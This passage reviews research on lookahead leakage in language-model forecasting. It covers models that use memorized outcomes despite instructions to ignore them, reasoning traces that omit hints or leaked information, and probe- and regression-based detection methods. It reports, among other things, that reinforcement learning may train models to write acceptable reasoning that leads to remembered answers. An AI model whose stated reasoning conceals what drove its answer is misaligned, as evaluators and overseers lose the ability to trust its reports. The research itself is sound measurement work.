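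Li and colleagues take the results for the most heavily traded markets as another sign that the models were using memory. Before the cutoff, the Claude models predicted these markets at least as well as the least traded ones, but after it they predicted them less well. However, the larger Qwen model showed the same change, and Li and colleagues say it could not have memorized either set, so something about the markets themselves may have changed.

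### The example forecasts

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* illustrates hidden knowledge with two pairs of questions, though these examples are weaker evidence than the scores. All four questions were answered with written reasoning, under an instruction to treat 1 January 2023 as the knowledge cutoff.

The question in the first pair was whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100%, and Finland joined that April. The model's reasoning included the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification of the new membership, which took place in March 2023. Since these events came after the instructed date and appear in the written reasoning, this is explicit knowledge and a clear failure to follow the instruction.

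The matching post-cutoff question was whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration, in June 2025. The same model estimated that about one country signed per month and calculated the chance of at least one signature as 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. It answered 67%, and no country signed. If 63% was the right estimate, there was a 37% chance that no country would sign, so one miss does not show that the reasoning was poor.

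The second pair is about ceasefires. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 at 4%, after reasoning from past conflicts and mentioning a rough starting point of 10–20%. There was no ceasefire. The low forecast could reflect knowledge of the outcome, but a well-informed person at the start of 2023 could also have given it.

The other question was whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. The ceasefire began on 27 November 2024, before the January 2025 cutoff that the paper gives for Gemini. (The forecast is attributed to Gemini 2.5 Pro in the paper's table but to DeepSeek-R1 in its text, and the paper lists the same cutoff for both.) In its reasoning, the model cited a report from 25 November 2024 that a 60-day deal was close. It multiplied a 70% chance of a deal by a 60% chance that the deal would hold, and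 ended up at 45%. Unless the model invented the report, it used news from almost two years after the instructed date and two days before the outcome. The model was therefore forecasting near the edge of its knowledge, although the paper presents this example as true ignorance.

### Why the reasoning models had larger gaps

The reasoning models forecast the post-cutoff questions well but also had the largest gaps. Reasoning models did much better than other models on causal questions with a prompted cutoff, but those tests scored only which answer a model chose.

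The researchers blame reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. They say it rewards both correct answers and reasoning that follows instructions. They argue that these goals conflict when a model already knows the outcome, so the model learns to write acceptable reasoning that leads to the remembered answer. They did not test this by comparing models with and without such training.

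A simpler explanation is that the reasoning models have memorized more. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among their developers' most capable models, while the other group includes smaller ones such as gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the instruction leaves 52% of the gap in both groups, the remaining gaps of 0.086 for the reasoning models and 0.064 for the others would correspond to original gaps of 0.165 and 0.123. The reasoning models would then have followed the instruction as well as the others did, but started with more knowledge to suppress.

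The grouping adds to the doubt. The gpt-oss models also write long reasoning traces, but the researchers put them in the other group. If the gpt-oss models' knowledge really ended in 2023, they would have known fewer of the outcomes, which would make that group's gap smaller whether or not reasoning had any effect.

Results from Qian and colleagues are compatible with both explanations. They told four large models to answer as of a past date, and compared each model's accuracy on facts from the period it knew about with its accuracy on later facts. Accuracy fell most for GPT-5, a reasoning model that also knew the most facts, from 83% to 39%. But Llama-3.3-70B, which knew the fewest, had the second-largest drop, from 51% to 29%. A better test would run the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, so that its training stayed the same.

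### A related test on financial facts

The study by Qian and colleagues is the closest to a replication so far. It covers 2,226 facts from 1999 to 2026, including monthly economic statistics, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. The model must choose the correct value from a short list in which each value appears twice, once with a claim to already know the outcome and once with a statement that the choice is a prediction. The researchers asked each question first with no date, then with an instruction to assume it was the last day of the previous month.

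| Model | Claimed to know the outcome | Chose the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

A random choice would be right about 27% of the time. The accuracy figures exclude statistics and prices for which repeating the previous month's value would have been correct. For three of the four models, the date almost eliminated claims of knowledge and left accuracy unchanged. In one case, GPT-5 was told that it was 31 December 2020 and asked to predict Intel's share price at the end of January. It said it did not know the outcome and chose the correct value, $55.51.

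This test asks the same questions with and without a date, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. The date had no effect on accuracy, while the earlier instruction in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* closed half the gap. Two differences between the tests may explain this. The prompt here asks the model to answer as it would have on a given date, but does not explicitly forbid later information. The model also chooses its answer from a list, which does not record its confidence as a Brier score would require.

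*Simulated Ignorance Fails* recommends using only questions that resolved after the cutoffs of every model tested. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters on past events, does this for 300 questions and 27 model configurations. The latest knowledge cutoff it assumes for any model is 10 March 2026, and the earliest date from which a model has to forecast is 11 March.

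## Why clean written reasoning does not show that the outcome went unused

Evaluators can check a reasoning trace for leakage by reading it, but a clean trace is evidence that the model didn't use the outcome only if the model would have mentioned using it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, GPT-4o judged about 98% of the traces written under the instruction to ignore later information to be free of it, yet the forecasts were still suspiciously good.

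### Searching for foreknowledge

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and an audit for what the paper calls foreknowledge. The auditor is a second language model that receives a very confident forecast that turned out to be correct, along with the question, the outcome, the supposed date of the forecast and the reasoning. It looks for statements of the result, later events described in the past tense, and news that nobody could have had before the event. It can search the web to check dates, and it must quote any suspicious passages. Its instructions also include a warning not to penalize good forecasting.

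The researchers checked 502 of the auditor's decisions by hand. The auditor had flagged 81 of these cases, of which 16 were real leaks, and had missed 9 leaks among the other 421. The researchers estimate from this that about 1.65% of all search results leaked, which is probably too low. Flagged cases made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of the full set of 4,411 results, so the sample overstates the share of leaks the auditor caught. If the 421 unflagged cases were typical, about 2% of all unflagged results leaked, and the overall rate was nearer 3%.

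The audit did catch one serious problem. When the system used gpt-oss-120b as its base model, 17% of its news searches returned later information, which affected 57% of the questions in a prediction-market set. The system had scored 0.108 on that set, slightly better than the market prices.

These leaks were all in retrieved documents, where an auditor can find them. To exclude leakage from the weights, Alur and colleagues relied on their choice of main model rather than on the audit. They used o3 because its training data ended before the events in their tests. The audit would be poorly suited to detecting leakage from the weights, since it starts from very confident forecasts. It would not cover a model's forecast of a 66% chance that Tarnholm, the invented battery maker, would go bankrupt.

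### Weighing the claims in a rationale

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measure how much each leaked statement contributes to a forecast. They first split the model's rationale (the evidence and argument it writes to support its answer) into individually checkable claims.

The next step is to date each claim by when it first became public. Some claims, such as definitions, need no date, and others, such as the outcome and its consequences, automatically count as leaks. For the rest, a language model judges whether the forecaster's date is plausible, and the system searches the web if it is not. In one example, Qwen3.5-35B had to forecast as of 1 September 2018 whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Three of its seven claims concerned Musk's settlement with the US securities regulator, which the model dated to late August.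 The settlement came on 29 September, so all three were leaks. A fourth claim gave the size of the fine.

The last step is to weight each claim by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. The researchers ask the model for its forecast again and again, each time showing it a different subset of the claims. A claim's Shapley value is the average change in the forecast when that claim is added, taken over every order in which the claims could be added. They then compute

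leaked share = total size of the leaked claims' values ÷ total size of all the claims' values.

Suppose a model forecasts Tarnholm's bankruptcy as of the end of June 2024. It writes that the company will miss a debt payment, which was public by then, and that its largest customer left in September, which was not. The model's forecasts might be as follows.

| Claims shown | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
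| Missed payment only | 0.30 |
| Lost customer only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Adding the missed payment first raises the forecast by 0.20, and adding it second raises it by 0.30, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. For the lost customer, the increases are 0.30 and 0.40, which average 0.35. The two values add up to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.70. The leaked share is 0.35 ÷ 0.60, or 58%.

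With 15 claims there are 32,768 subsets, so for longer rationales Zhang and colleagues estimate the values from a sample of at most 1,200.

They tested the measure on three models, using 1,942 questions that resolved before all the models' cutoffs and 827 that resolved after them. The models had no search tool and were prompted to use only information from before a given date. On the later questions, whose outcomes the models could not have learned, the leaked share was 0.2–0.6%. On the earlier ones it was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The measure therefore gives few false positives and detects some real leakage, but this comparison cannot show how much it misses.

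A leaked share also doesn't measure how much a leak helps. When Qwen3.5-35B predicted the average salary in basketball player Kevin Durant's 2019 contract, one of its five claims stated the actual deal, worth about $41 million a year. That claim received only 22% of the weight. Another claim gave the league's maximum salary, about $39.9 million, which leads to nearly the same answer, and Shapley values divide credit between claims that support the same forecast.

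### Influence without a claim

The method measures only the effect of claims the model wrote down. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the forecast with all the claims and the forecast with none, so they leave out anything that already affects the forecast with none. Suppose the model has learned of Tarnholm's bankruptcy. It forecasts 0.60 when given only the question and 0.66 after writing only about the missed payment. The missed payment has a Shapley value of 0.06 and is not a leak, so the leaked share is zero, even though the model would have forecast 0.30 if it had not learned of the bankruptcy.

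Leakage can also make a clean claim look more important than it is. Training on reports of the collapse can strengthen the model's reaction to the announcement, and the method attributes that whole reaction to the announcement, which is legitimate evidence.

One of the paper's tests shows how hard a clean rationale is to interpret. Each model reviewed its claims, discarded those it judged too late, and forecast again from the rest. This lowered the leaked share of all three models, to 1.6%, 1.7% and 0.8%, but their Brier scores hardly changed. Qwen's went from 0.195 to 0.201, Kimi's stayed at 0.132, and Claude's went from 0.161 to 0.160. The discarded claims may have contributed little, or the outcomes may have kept influencing the forecasts without them, because the models still had the same weights.

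The effect was larger where later events mattered more. In 100 tests, Qwen ranked five companies by their share returns over the six months from December 2019, which covered the start of the pandemic. On a scale where random rankings average 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, it scored 0.704 with only the date instruction and 0.602 after discarding claims. Zhang and colleagues' full system, which also searches for older evidence and checks dates on the web, scored 0.613. They assume that an honest analyst could have produced this result before the pandemic. If the tests were independent, chance would rarely give an average above 0.55, so some real skill or some remaining memory must explain why the system scored higher than that.

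In one of these tests, the full system ranked the vaccine maker Moderna first out of five healthcare companies, and Moderna did have the highest return. The leaked share was zero, and the rationale cited the company's recovery in 2019. An analyst might have made the same choice for the same reason, but a model that remembered the vaccine might also have chosen Moderna and given that rationale.

### When a trace is faithful

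*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the process that produced the answer. It found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions, for instance when a model gives the same answer to two logically opposed questions and argues for it differently each time. Written reasoning that contains no later information is therefore good evidence against leakage only if it is also faithful.

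Nobody can directly observe the process that produces a model's answer, so researchers usually add an influence that they control. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch and should appear in a faithful reasoning trace.

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time in that test, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning traces that left out these hints were longer than those that acknowledged them, so a detailed argument doesn't guarantee that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning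 to reward models for exploiting hints. The models came to rely on the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Other results are more encouraging. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young repeated the test with six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. However, the rates depend on how the traces are classified, and three methods applied to the same traces gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

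An audit's result also depends on which text the auditor reads. Reasoning models write a trace and then a separate answer, which may include its own explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Such words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. An audit of the answer alone would miss more than half the cases. Zhang and colleagues' method has this weakness because it examines a rationale that the model writes as part of its answer.

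The 11.8% is a rough figure. Young's search words included "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily appear in a trace of several thousand words that never refers to the hint. Counting those matches would make the traces seem to acknowledge the hint more often than they did. But some models would have chosen the same wrong option without the hint, so they had no influence from it to acknowledge.

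None of these rates applies directly to leaked outcomes. A hint is a sentence in the prompt, which the model can quote in its reasoning. An outcome learned in training may affect a forecast only by making one answer seem more likely, which gives the model nothing specific to mention. The model may therefore mention leaked outcomes less often than hints, but the hint experiments did not test this.

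### Removing and planting evidence

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to forecasts and compared the traces with the model's activations. Its main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained for forecasting. The prompt usually contains about five news articles and an open question, such as which court will hold a hearing. The model writes its reasoning, a short answer and the probability that the answer is correct.

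The researchers trained probes to predict whether the answer would turn out to be correct. Since every token has its own list of activations, they first had to pool these lists into one summary, and they tried three ways of doing it. Mean pooling takes the plain average over all N tokens:

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) ÷ N.

Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with token i weighted in proportion to exp(xᵢ · q). Training sets the list q, so the probe can give the most informative tokens more weight. Covariance pooling records which features of the activations occur together. It computes two sets of 64 weighted sums for each token, multiplies every sum in one set by every sum in the other, and averages the 4,096 products over the tokens. A linear probe then turns each summary into a probability.

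The covariance probe worked best, but it distinguished correct answers from wrong ones no better than the model's stated probability did. Both scored about 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. The probe's probabilities were more realistic. When the model gave a probability of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. The average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.093 for the model and 0.044 for the probe. Simply rescaling the model's numbers might close much of that gap, so this result is weak evidence of unstated knowledge. The evidence is better for a second model, GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe also distinguished correct answers from wrong ones more reliably than the stated probability did (0.78 against 0.69).

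To test the reasoning traces, Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the prompts of 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the probabilities. In 460 comparisons, removing the article moved the forecast by more than 0.05. In 107 of these, or 23%, the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt. Across all comparisons, the rank correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the text was only 0.22.

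The probe followed the forecasts more closely than the text did. Its readings had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the size of the shifts and moved in the same direction as the forecast 84% of the time. Even in the 107 cases where the text did not change, the direction matched 79% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, though the experiment gives no evidence that the model intended to hide anything.

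There are three reasons for caution about these figures:

- The 0.57 also covers 489 cases from a different experiment, in which the researchers added a false article, while the 0.22 covers only the removals. The two correlations are therefore not a like-for-like comparison.
- The text measure counts shared words and character sequences. A trace could change its argument in one decisive sentence and still look almost the same.
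- Some of the shifts may be noise. If a model's stated probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.07, over a third of the comparisons would exceed 0.05 even if no article had any influence. That is about the proportion the researchers observed.

In the experiment with false articles, Claude Sonnet wrote one misleading article for each of the 489 questions. The forecasting model accepted the article's evidence and cited it in 81.2% of cases, and mentioned but resisted it in 14.7%. In 12 cases it followed the article without mentioning it, which is 2.9% of the cases where the article influenced it. This is the study's best evidence that reasoning traces can be informative.

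The researchers acknowledge that the 2.9% and the 23% measure different things. One measures whether a trace mentions an article, and the other whether the trace's wording changes when an article is removed. If the remaining articles report the same facts, the reasoning may justifiably change little. The false article also stood out because it was the only one that supported its conclusion. A learned outcome that pushes the forecast in the same direction as the real evidence may be more like one of several articles that agree, but this is a guess.

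### Forecasts fixed before the reasoning

The last experiment used a larger model from the same family, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. The researchers inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt, which forced the model to answer immediately, and compared these answers with its normal ones. The forced answer matched the model's most common normal answer for 67% of questions on the main test set, and for 64% and 56% on two sets of later news questions. The average probability the model gave for each question was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main set.

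Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and ended at the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Reasoning mainly made the model more certain of the answer it already favoured.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to read the final answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b while the models were still reasoning. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could read the answer long before it appeared in the text. On hard science questions that needed several steps, the models seemed to work the answer out as they wrote. A forecasting question whose outcome the model has memorized is effectively a recall question, so probes could probably read its answer early too.

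A learned outcome could set the forecast before the trace begins, and the model could then write a sensible argument from base rates and old news that leads to the same number. This would explain how a trace can be clean while the forecast is too good. It remains a hypothesis, because Sarfati and colleagues changed the evidence in the prompt and never the outcomes in the training data. Two test questions in their paper concern events of June and August 2025, after the release of Qwen3-8B, so the base model can hardly have learned those outcomes. The study shows that a trace can omit an influence from the prompt, but it did not measure how often a trace omits an influence from the weights.

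### What a leakage probe would need

The probes in that study estimate whether an answer is correct, so they would not detect leakage without changes. A high reading could mean that the model remembers the outcome or that the question is easy.

A probe for leakage would instead need training examples labeled by whether the model had learned the outcome in training. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can supply that label. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, notes that memorization cannot be measured directly without the training data. It instead showed a model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. As with recall queries, a failure is only weak evidence that the model has not memorized the material. For forecasts, researchers could search the published training data of a fully open model, such as those in the OLMo family,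 but a search for reports of Tarnholm's bankruptcy would miss an article that mentions only "the former Tarnholm plant". They could get more reliable labels by adding invented outcomes to the training data of one copy of a model and not another.

The easiest label is whether a question resolved before or after the cutoff, but a probe could score perfectly by recognizing the year in the question, without detecting any knowledge of the outcome. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a similar mistake. The probes seemed to identify which of three kinds of reasoning a question required, but the questions of each kind came from a different dataset, and the probes had learned the format. As one check, the study used regression to remove from the activations everything that format could predict, then tested the probes again. Researchers could do the same with dates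 and topics.

The probe would then have to pass a test on questions about events before and after the model's training cutoff, none of them used to train the probe. Its readings should drop where the model's knowledge ends, and the drop should come later for a model with a later cutoff given the same questions.

To show that the forecast used the outcome that such a probe found, researchers would need to change the relevant activations and see whether the forecast moves back towards what a forecaster who didn't know the outcome would say.

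No one appears to have published a probe of this kind for forecasts. The nearest work concerns memorized answers to benchmark questions. *LogitTrace* (2025) looks for contaminated questions by tracking how a model's predictions change from layer to layer. In one of its examples, a model produced the correct answer and a full written solution from only a few keywords of the original problem. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a study in which Yan and colleagues came closer to a causal test by altering activations and individual neurons. They argue that a model's middle layers retrieve memorized answers and its later layers adapt to what was retrieved. It is unclear whether these methods would work for forecasts, because a benchmark answer is usually a fixed string that the model either reproduces or does not, whereas a learned outcome may only shift a forecast from 30% to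 66%.

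## Detecting leakage from a model's answers

Reasoning traces can leave out an outcome the model learned in training, and probes need access to the model's weights, so some economists look for leakage in the answers alone. Their tests compare many answers because a single one can't reveal leakage. In the June 2026 version of *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan check whether a model forecasts better when it seems to remember the outcome. Eliseev and Seleznev ask a model for the same forecast twice and change only the dates.

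### The recall query

On 28 July 2020 a headline read "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". Gao, Jiang and Yan showed it to Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and asked whether the news was good, bad or neutral for Kodak's share price in the short term. The model answered "good" with a stated confidence of 1.0. Kodak's shares closed 318% higher on 29 July 2020.

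The model may have memorized the surge from its training data, since it was widely reported. But the headline already reported that the price had tripled, so a model trained without any data about 29 July could easily have answered "good" too.

To measure memory separately, the researchers use a recall query. For Kodak, they ask the model whether the closing price on 29 July 2020 went up or down from the previous trading day. The model must reply "up", "down" or "unknown", using only what it recalls about that date. The query contains no headline, and it gives the date of the outcome, not of the news. The researchers then read the probability of each reply. The probability of "up" was about 0.9999.

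They calculate two numbers from these probabilities:

lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

recalled direction = P(up) − P(down)

If the probabilities are 0.5 for "up", 0.3 for "down" and 0.2 for "unknown", the propensity is 0.8 and the recalled direction is 0.2. The propensity measures how likely the model is to answer "up" or "down", correctly or not. If a service doesn't provide token probabilities, a researcher can estimate them by sending the same query many times and counting the replies.

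The paper's January 2026 version instead estimated whether the headline had been in the training data. The recall query is more relevant because it tests for knowledge of the outcome. It can still miss memories, because recall gives only a lower bound on what a model has encoded.

### The regression

The next step is to see whether the model's forecasts are more accurate when the propensity is high. The researchers code the model's label for each headline as 1 (good), 0 (neutral) or −1 (bad), and fit the equation

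next-day return = a × label + b × propensity + c × (label × propensity) + company and date effects.

The company and date effects account for each company's average return and for days when the whole market moved. When the propensity is 0, a headline that the model labels "good" goes with a return *a* points higher than one it labels "neutral". When the propensity is 1, the difference is *a* + *c*. If *c* is positive, the labels predict returns better where the model's answers indicate that it remembers those returns, which is what leakage would produce.

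### Why heavy leakage can escape

Gao, Jiang and Yan justify this test with the model of leakage introduced earlier, now with an extra factor, γ:

outcome = μ + ε

forecast = μ + γLε

As before, μ is the legitimate signal, ε is the surprise nobody could have predicted, and L is the strength of the model's memory, from 0 to 1. The new factor, γ, is the share of the remembered surprise that gets into the forecast. L and γ are separate because a model can remember an outcome without using it. The researchers can't observe L, so they use the lookahead propensity in its place.

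The slope in a regression of outcomes on forecasts is their covariance divided by the variance of the forecasts. Let V be the variance of μ and σ² the variance of ε. Since μ and ε are uncorrelated, the terms that multiply one by the other average to zero, leaving

covariance = V + γLσ²

variance of the forecasts = V + γ²L²σ²

slope = (V + γLσ²) ÷ (V + γ²L²σ²).

The forecast error is ε − γLε, so the mean squared error is (1 − γL)²σ². The table gives both quantities for an outcome that is hard to predict, with V = 0.1 and σ² = 1.

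| γL | Slope | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A small leak makes the slope steeper because the forecast moves only a little in the direction of the surprise. When γL is 0.2, a surprise of 1 point moves the forecast by 0.2 points, so small differences between forecasts go with large differences between outcomes. In this example, the slope peaks when γL is about 0.23. As the leak grows further, the forecasts spread out to match the outcomes and the slope falls. If the leak is complete, the forecast equals the outcome and the slope is 1, the same as for an honest forecaster.

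The regression detects leakage only if the slope rises with memory, so it can miss the worst contamination. Jingyu He (2026) describes the extreme case in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. If a model has no memory of half the outcomes and repeats the other half perfectly, the slope is 1 in both halves and c is zero. The June version excludes this case by assuming that γ is below 1, but this helps little if γ is 0.95, because the slope at full memory is then only 1.05. Gao, Jiang and Yan also have to assume that the slope doesn't fall as propensity rises, and they suggest checking this by estimating the slope separately for low, middle and high propensities.

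The problem is less serious for their own data, which use labels of 1, 0 and −1, than for probabilities. The labels can't spread out as leakage grows, so the slope gets steeper as they match the true direction more often. Probabilities can spread out, so the slope can be 1 with or without leakage. A well-calibrated forecaster without the outcomes has a slope of 1, because events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. A model that has memorized every outcome and answers only 0% or 100% also has a slope of 1. Anyone who applies the test to ordinary forecasting questions should therefore also check the Brier scores.

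### Stock returns and company investment

The stock test uses 91,357 headlines about 1,587 US companies from January 2012 to December 2023. The researchers first split the sample in half by propensity to check whether the recall queries contained any information about returns. In the upper half, where propensity averaged 0.79, a one-unit increase in recalled direction was associated with a 0.31 percentage point higher return. In the lower half, where propensity averaged 0.04, the estimate was −0.16 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

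Recall therefore predicted returns only where the model committed to an answer. This suggests that "unknown" was often accurate, and that the model had little to recall on those days. But the evidence is thin, because the margin of error in the lower half is about ±0.9, wide enough to include the upper half's 0.31. The margin is wide because the recalled direction hardly varies when nearly all the probability is on "unknown". Making the model choose between "up" and "down" on those days would better test whether it had nothing to recall.

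The committed answers don't seem to have been very accurate either. Half of the returns were gains or losses of more than about 1%. If the model had always recalled the direction correctly, the estimate in the upper half would probably have been 0.8 or more. A high propensity suggests that the model will answer, but some of those answers must have been guesses.

In the second application, the model predicts how much companies invest. It reads the opening of an earnings call and rates, on a five-point scale from −1 to 1, whether the company plans to cut or raise its capital expenditure. The outcome is capital expenditure two quarters later, as a percentage of the company's assets. The recall query asks, for example, whether Amazon's capital expenditure rose or fell in the third quarter of 2020. The sample has 106,994 company-quarters from 3,920 companies between 2006 and 2020.

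The table gives the main results. A t-statistic above about 2 means that chance alone would rarely produce the estimate.

| | Stock returns | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Average propensity | 0.414 | 0.028 |
| Effect of the label, ignoring propensity | 0.209 | 0.547 |
| Effect at propensity 0 (a) | 0.141 | 0.534 |
| Extra effect at propensity 1 (c) | 0.162 (t = 3.64) | 0.512 (t = 2.01) |
| Effect of the label after the cutoff | 0.436 | 0.230 |
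| t-statistic of c after the cutoff | 1.06 | 1.35 |

Both values of c are positive, as we would expect from leakage, though the one for investment is only just significant. Both results also held when the researchers controlled for the probability the model gave to its chosen label. The propensity therefore measures more than the model's confidence in its forecast.

The effect is much larger for stock returns than for investment. At the average propensity, the extra effect on stock returns is 0.162 × 0.414 = 0.067 points, about a third of the label's total effect. For investment it is 0.512 × 0.028 = 0.014 points, less than 3% of the total. Gao, Jiang and Yan report 12% for investment, but that is the effect of raising the propensity by one standard deviation, and one standard deviation is more than four times the average. For most earnings calls, the model answered "unknown" with near-certainty.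 If the test is right, leakage contributed little to the investment forecasts as a whole.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Headlines on high-propensity days may also be more informative. Models remember heavily covered days best, and news of a takeover or a failed drug trial gets more coverage than a routine product launch and moves the price more. The labels would then predict returns better on high-propensity days even if the model used no memory. The company and date effects don't remove this problem, because they adjust for the average return and not for how strongly prices react to news.

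In a crisis, a model can guess that a company cut its spending without remembering anything about that company. The yearly averages in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* make this a real concern. For stocks, the propensity was between 0.31 and 0.61 in every year from 2012 to 2019, then jumped to 0.88 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. For investment, it was 0.005 in 2007, 0.045 in 2008 and 0.012 in 2009.

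Gao, Jiang and Yan answer this objection by repeating the test on events after the cutoff. The pattern should persist there if important news explains it, and vanish if memory does. They used 7,568 headlines from 2024 and 6,744 company-quarters whose outcomes fell in the first three quarters of that year. The estimate of c was not statistically significant in either sample.

This check is weak because the propensity barely varies after the cutoff. For the 2024 headlines, it averaged 0.000007, with a standard deviation of about 0.000006, which is too little variation to estimate its effect precisely. Before the cutoff, an increase of one standard deviation in propensity raised the label's effect by 0.067 points. After the cutoff, the estimate was 0.058 points, with a margin of error of about ±0.11, which is consistent with no effect or with one as large as before.

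The investment data give a clearer reason for caution, because the recalled direction predicted capital expenditure after the cutoff, with a t-statistic of 2.98, although the model can't have remembered those outcomes. For this check the researchers had to compare companies within an industry instead of each company with itself. The tiny probabilities likely reflected which companies tend to invest heavily. If so, the recall query picks up some general knowledge about companies along with memories of particular quarters.

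It's also surprising that the headline labels predicted returns better in 2024 than before, with an effect of 0.436 compared with 0.209, because leakage should have made the earlier figure higher. One year can differ from the previous twelve for many reasons, so this doesn't rule out leakage. But the regression implies an effect of only 0.141 for headlines whose outcomes the model doesn't remember, less than a third of the 2024 effect. Whatever changed between the two periods mattered more than the estimated leakage. The 2024 result is also good evidence that the model can judge headlines without knowing what happened next.

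The propensity also fell gradually before the stated cutoff of December 2023. For stocks, it fell to 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022 and 0.016 in 2023, probably because the training data contained less about more recent trading days. An evaluator who relied on the stated cutoff would have treated 2023 as heavily contaminated, even though the model could recall almost nothing about it.

The January version of the paper contains a check that is in some ways stronger. It measures a headline's familiarity by the probabilities the model assigns to the least predictable fifth of the headline's tokens. Headlines still differ on this measure after a training cutoff, so the regression can still estimate the effect of familiarity. The check used an older model, Llama-2, and headlines from September 2023 to December 2024, after the model's release. The extra effect of familiarity was positive before the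 release and slightly negative after it, and the earlier estimate was higher than about 97% of those from resampling the later data. This supports the memory explanation for stock returns, although a familiar headline is only indirect evidence that the model has memorized the next day's price.

The recall query and the forecasting prompt are different questions, so a model's answer to the first is not conclusive evidence of what it used to answer the second. A model may recall a price when asked for it but not use it when judging a headline, as GPT-4o seems to have done when asked to "forecast" the S&P 500. A model can also fail to recall an outcome from a name and a date, but remember it when given the details in a headline.

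Jingyu He proposes two further checks. The first is to hide the company's name and see how the label changes. If restoring the name moves the label towards the recalled direction, the memory is probably affecting the forecast. The second is to replace the propensity for the right company and date with that for a wrong company or date. If c is still positive, the test is responding to how prominent the news was.

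### Changing the date

The fake date tests don't require measuring what a model remembers. Eliseev and Seleznev, economists at the Bank of Russia, gave three models the same US statistics and the same prompted cutoff, and had them forecast under both the true date and a fake one, February 2030.

The test assumes that the model follows the instruction and uses only the statistics in the prompt and what it knew from before the cutoff. It also assumes that a model restricted in this way would make the same forecast whatever the date. If both assumptions are true, the two versions should produce the same spread of forecasts, so a difference between the spreads means that at least one assumption is false.

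For every possible value, the researchers worked out what share of each version's 100 forecasts was at or below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose 80% of the true-date forecasts put the interest rate at 1% or lower, but only 30% of the 2030 forecasts do. The test statistic is then at least 0.5. The researchers then shuffled all 200 forecasts into two random groups 10,000 times. The probability for each date is the share of shuffles that gave a gap at least as large as the real one. Because they tested 80 dates, they multiplied the smallest probability by 80. Even after this correction, all three models failed the test for interest rates, inflation and growth.

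The forecasts for 2010 to 2012 are an example of a failure. When the models were given the true date, they nearly always expected the Federal Reserve's interest rate to stay close to zero, as it did throughout those years. They often expected it to rise when the same statistics were dated 2030.

Two dates with similar statistics provide an even better example. The prompt for November 2008 gave growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. The prompt for May 2021 gave growth of 0.4%, inflation of 4.2% and an interest rate of zero. When the prompt gave the true date instead of 2030, the models forecast lower growth in the 2008 case and higher growth in the 2021 case. The statistics were identical within each comparison, so the models must have used the date to distinguish a recession from a recovery.

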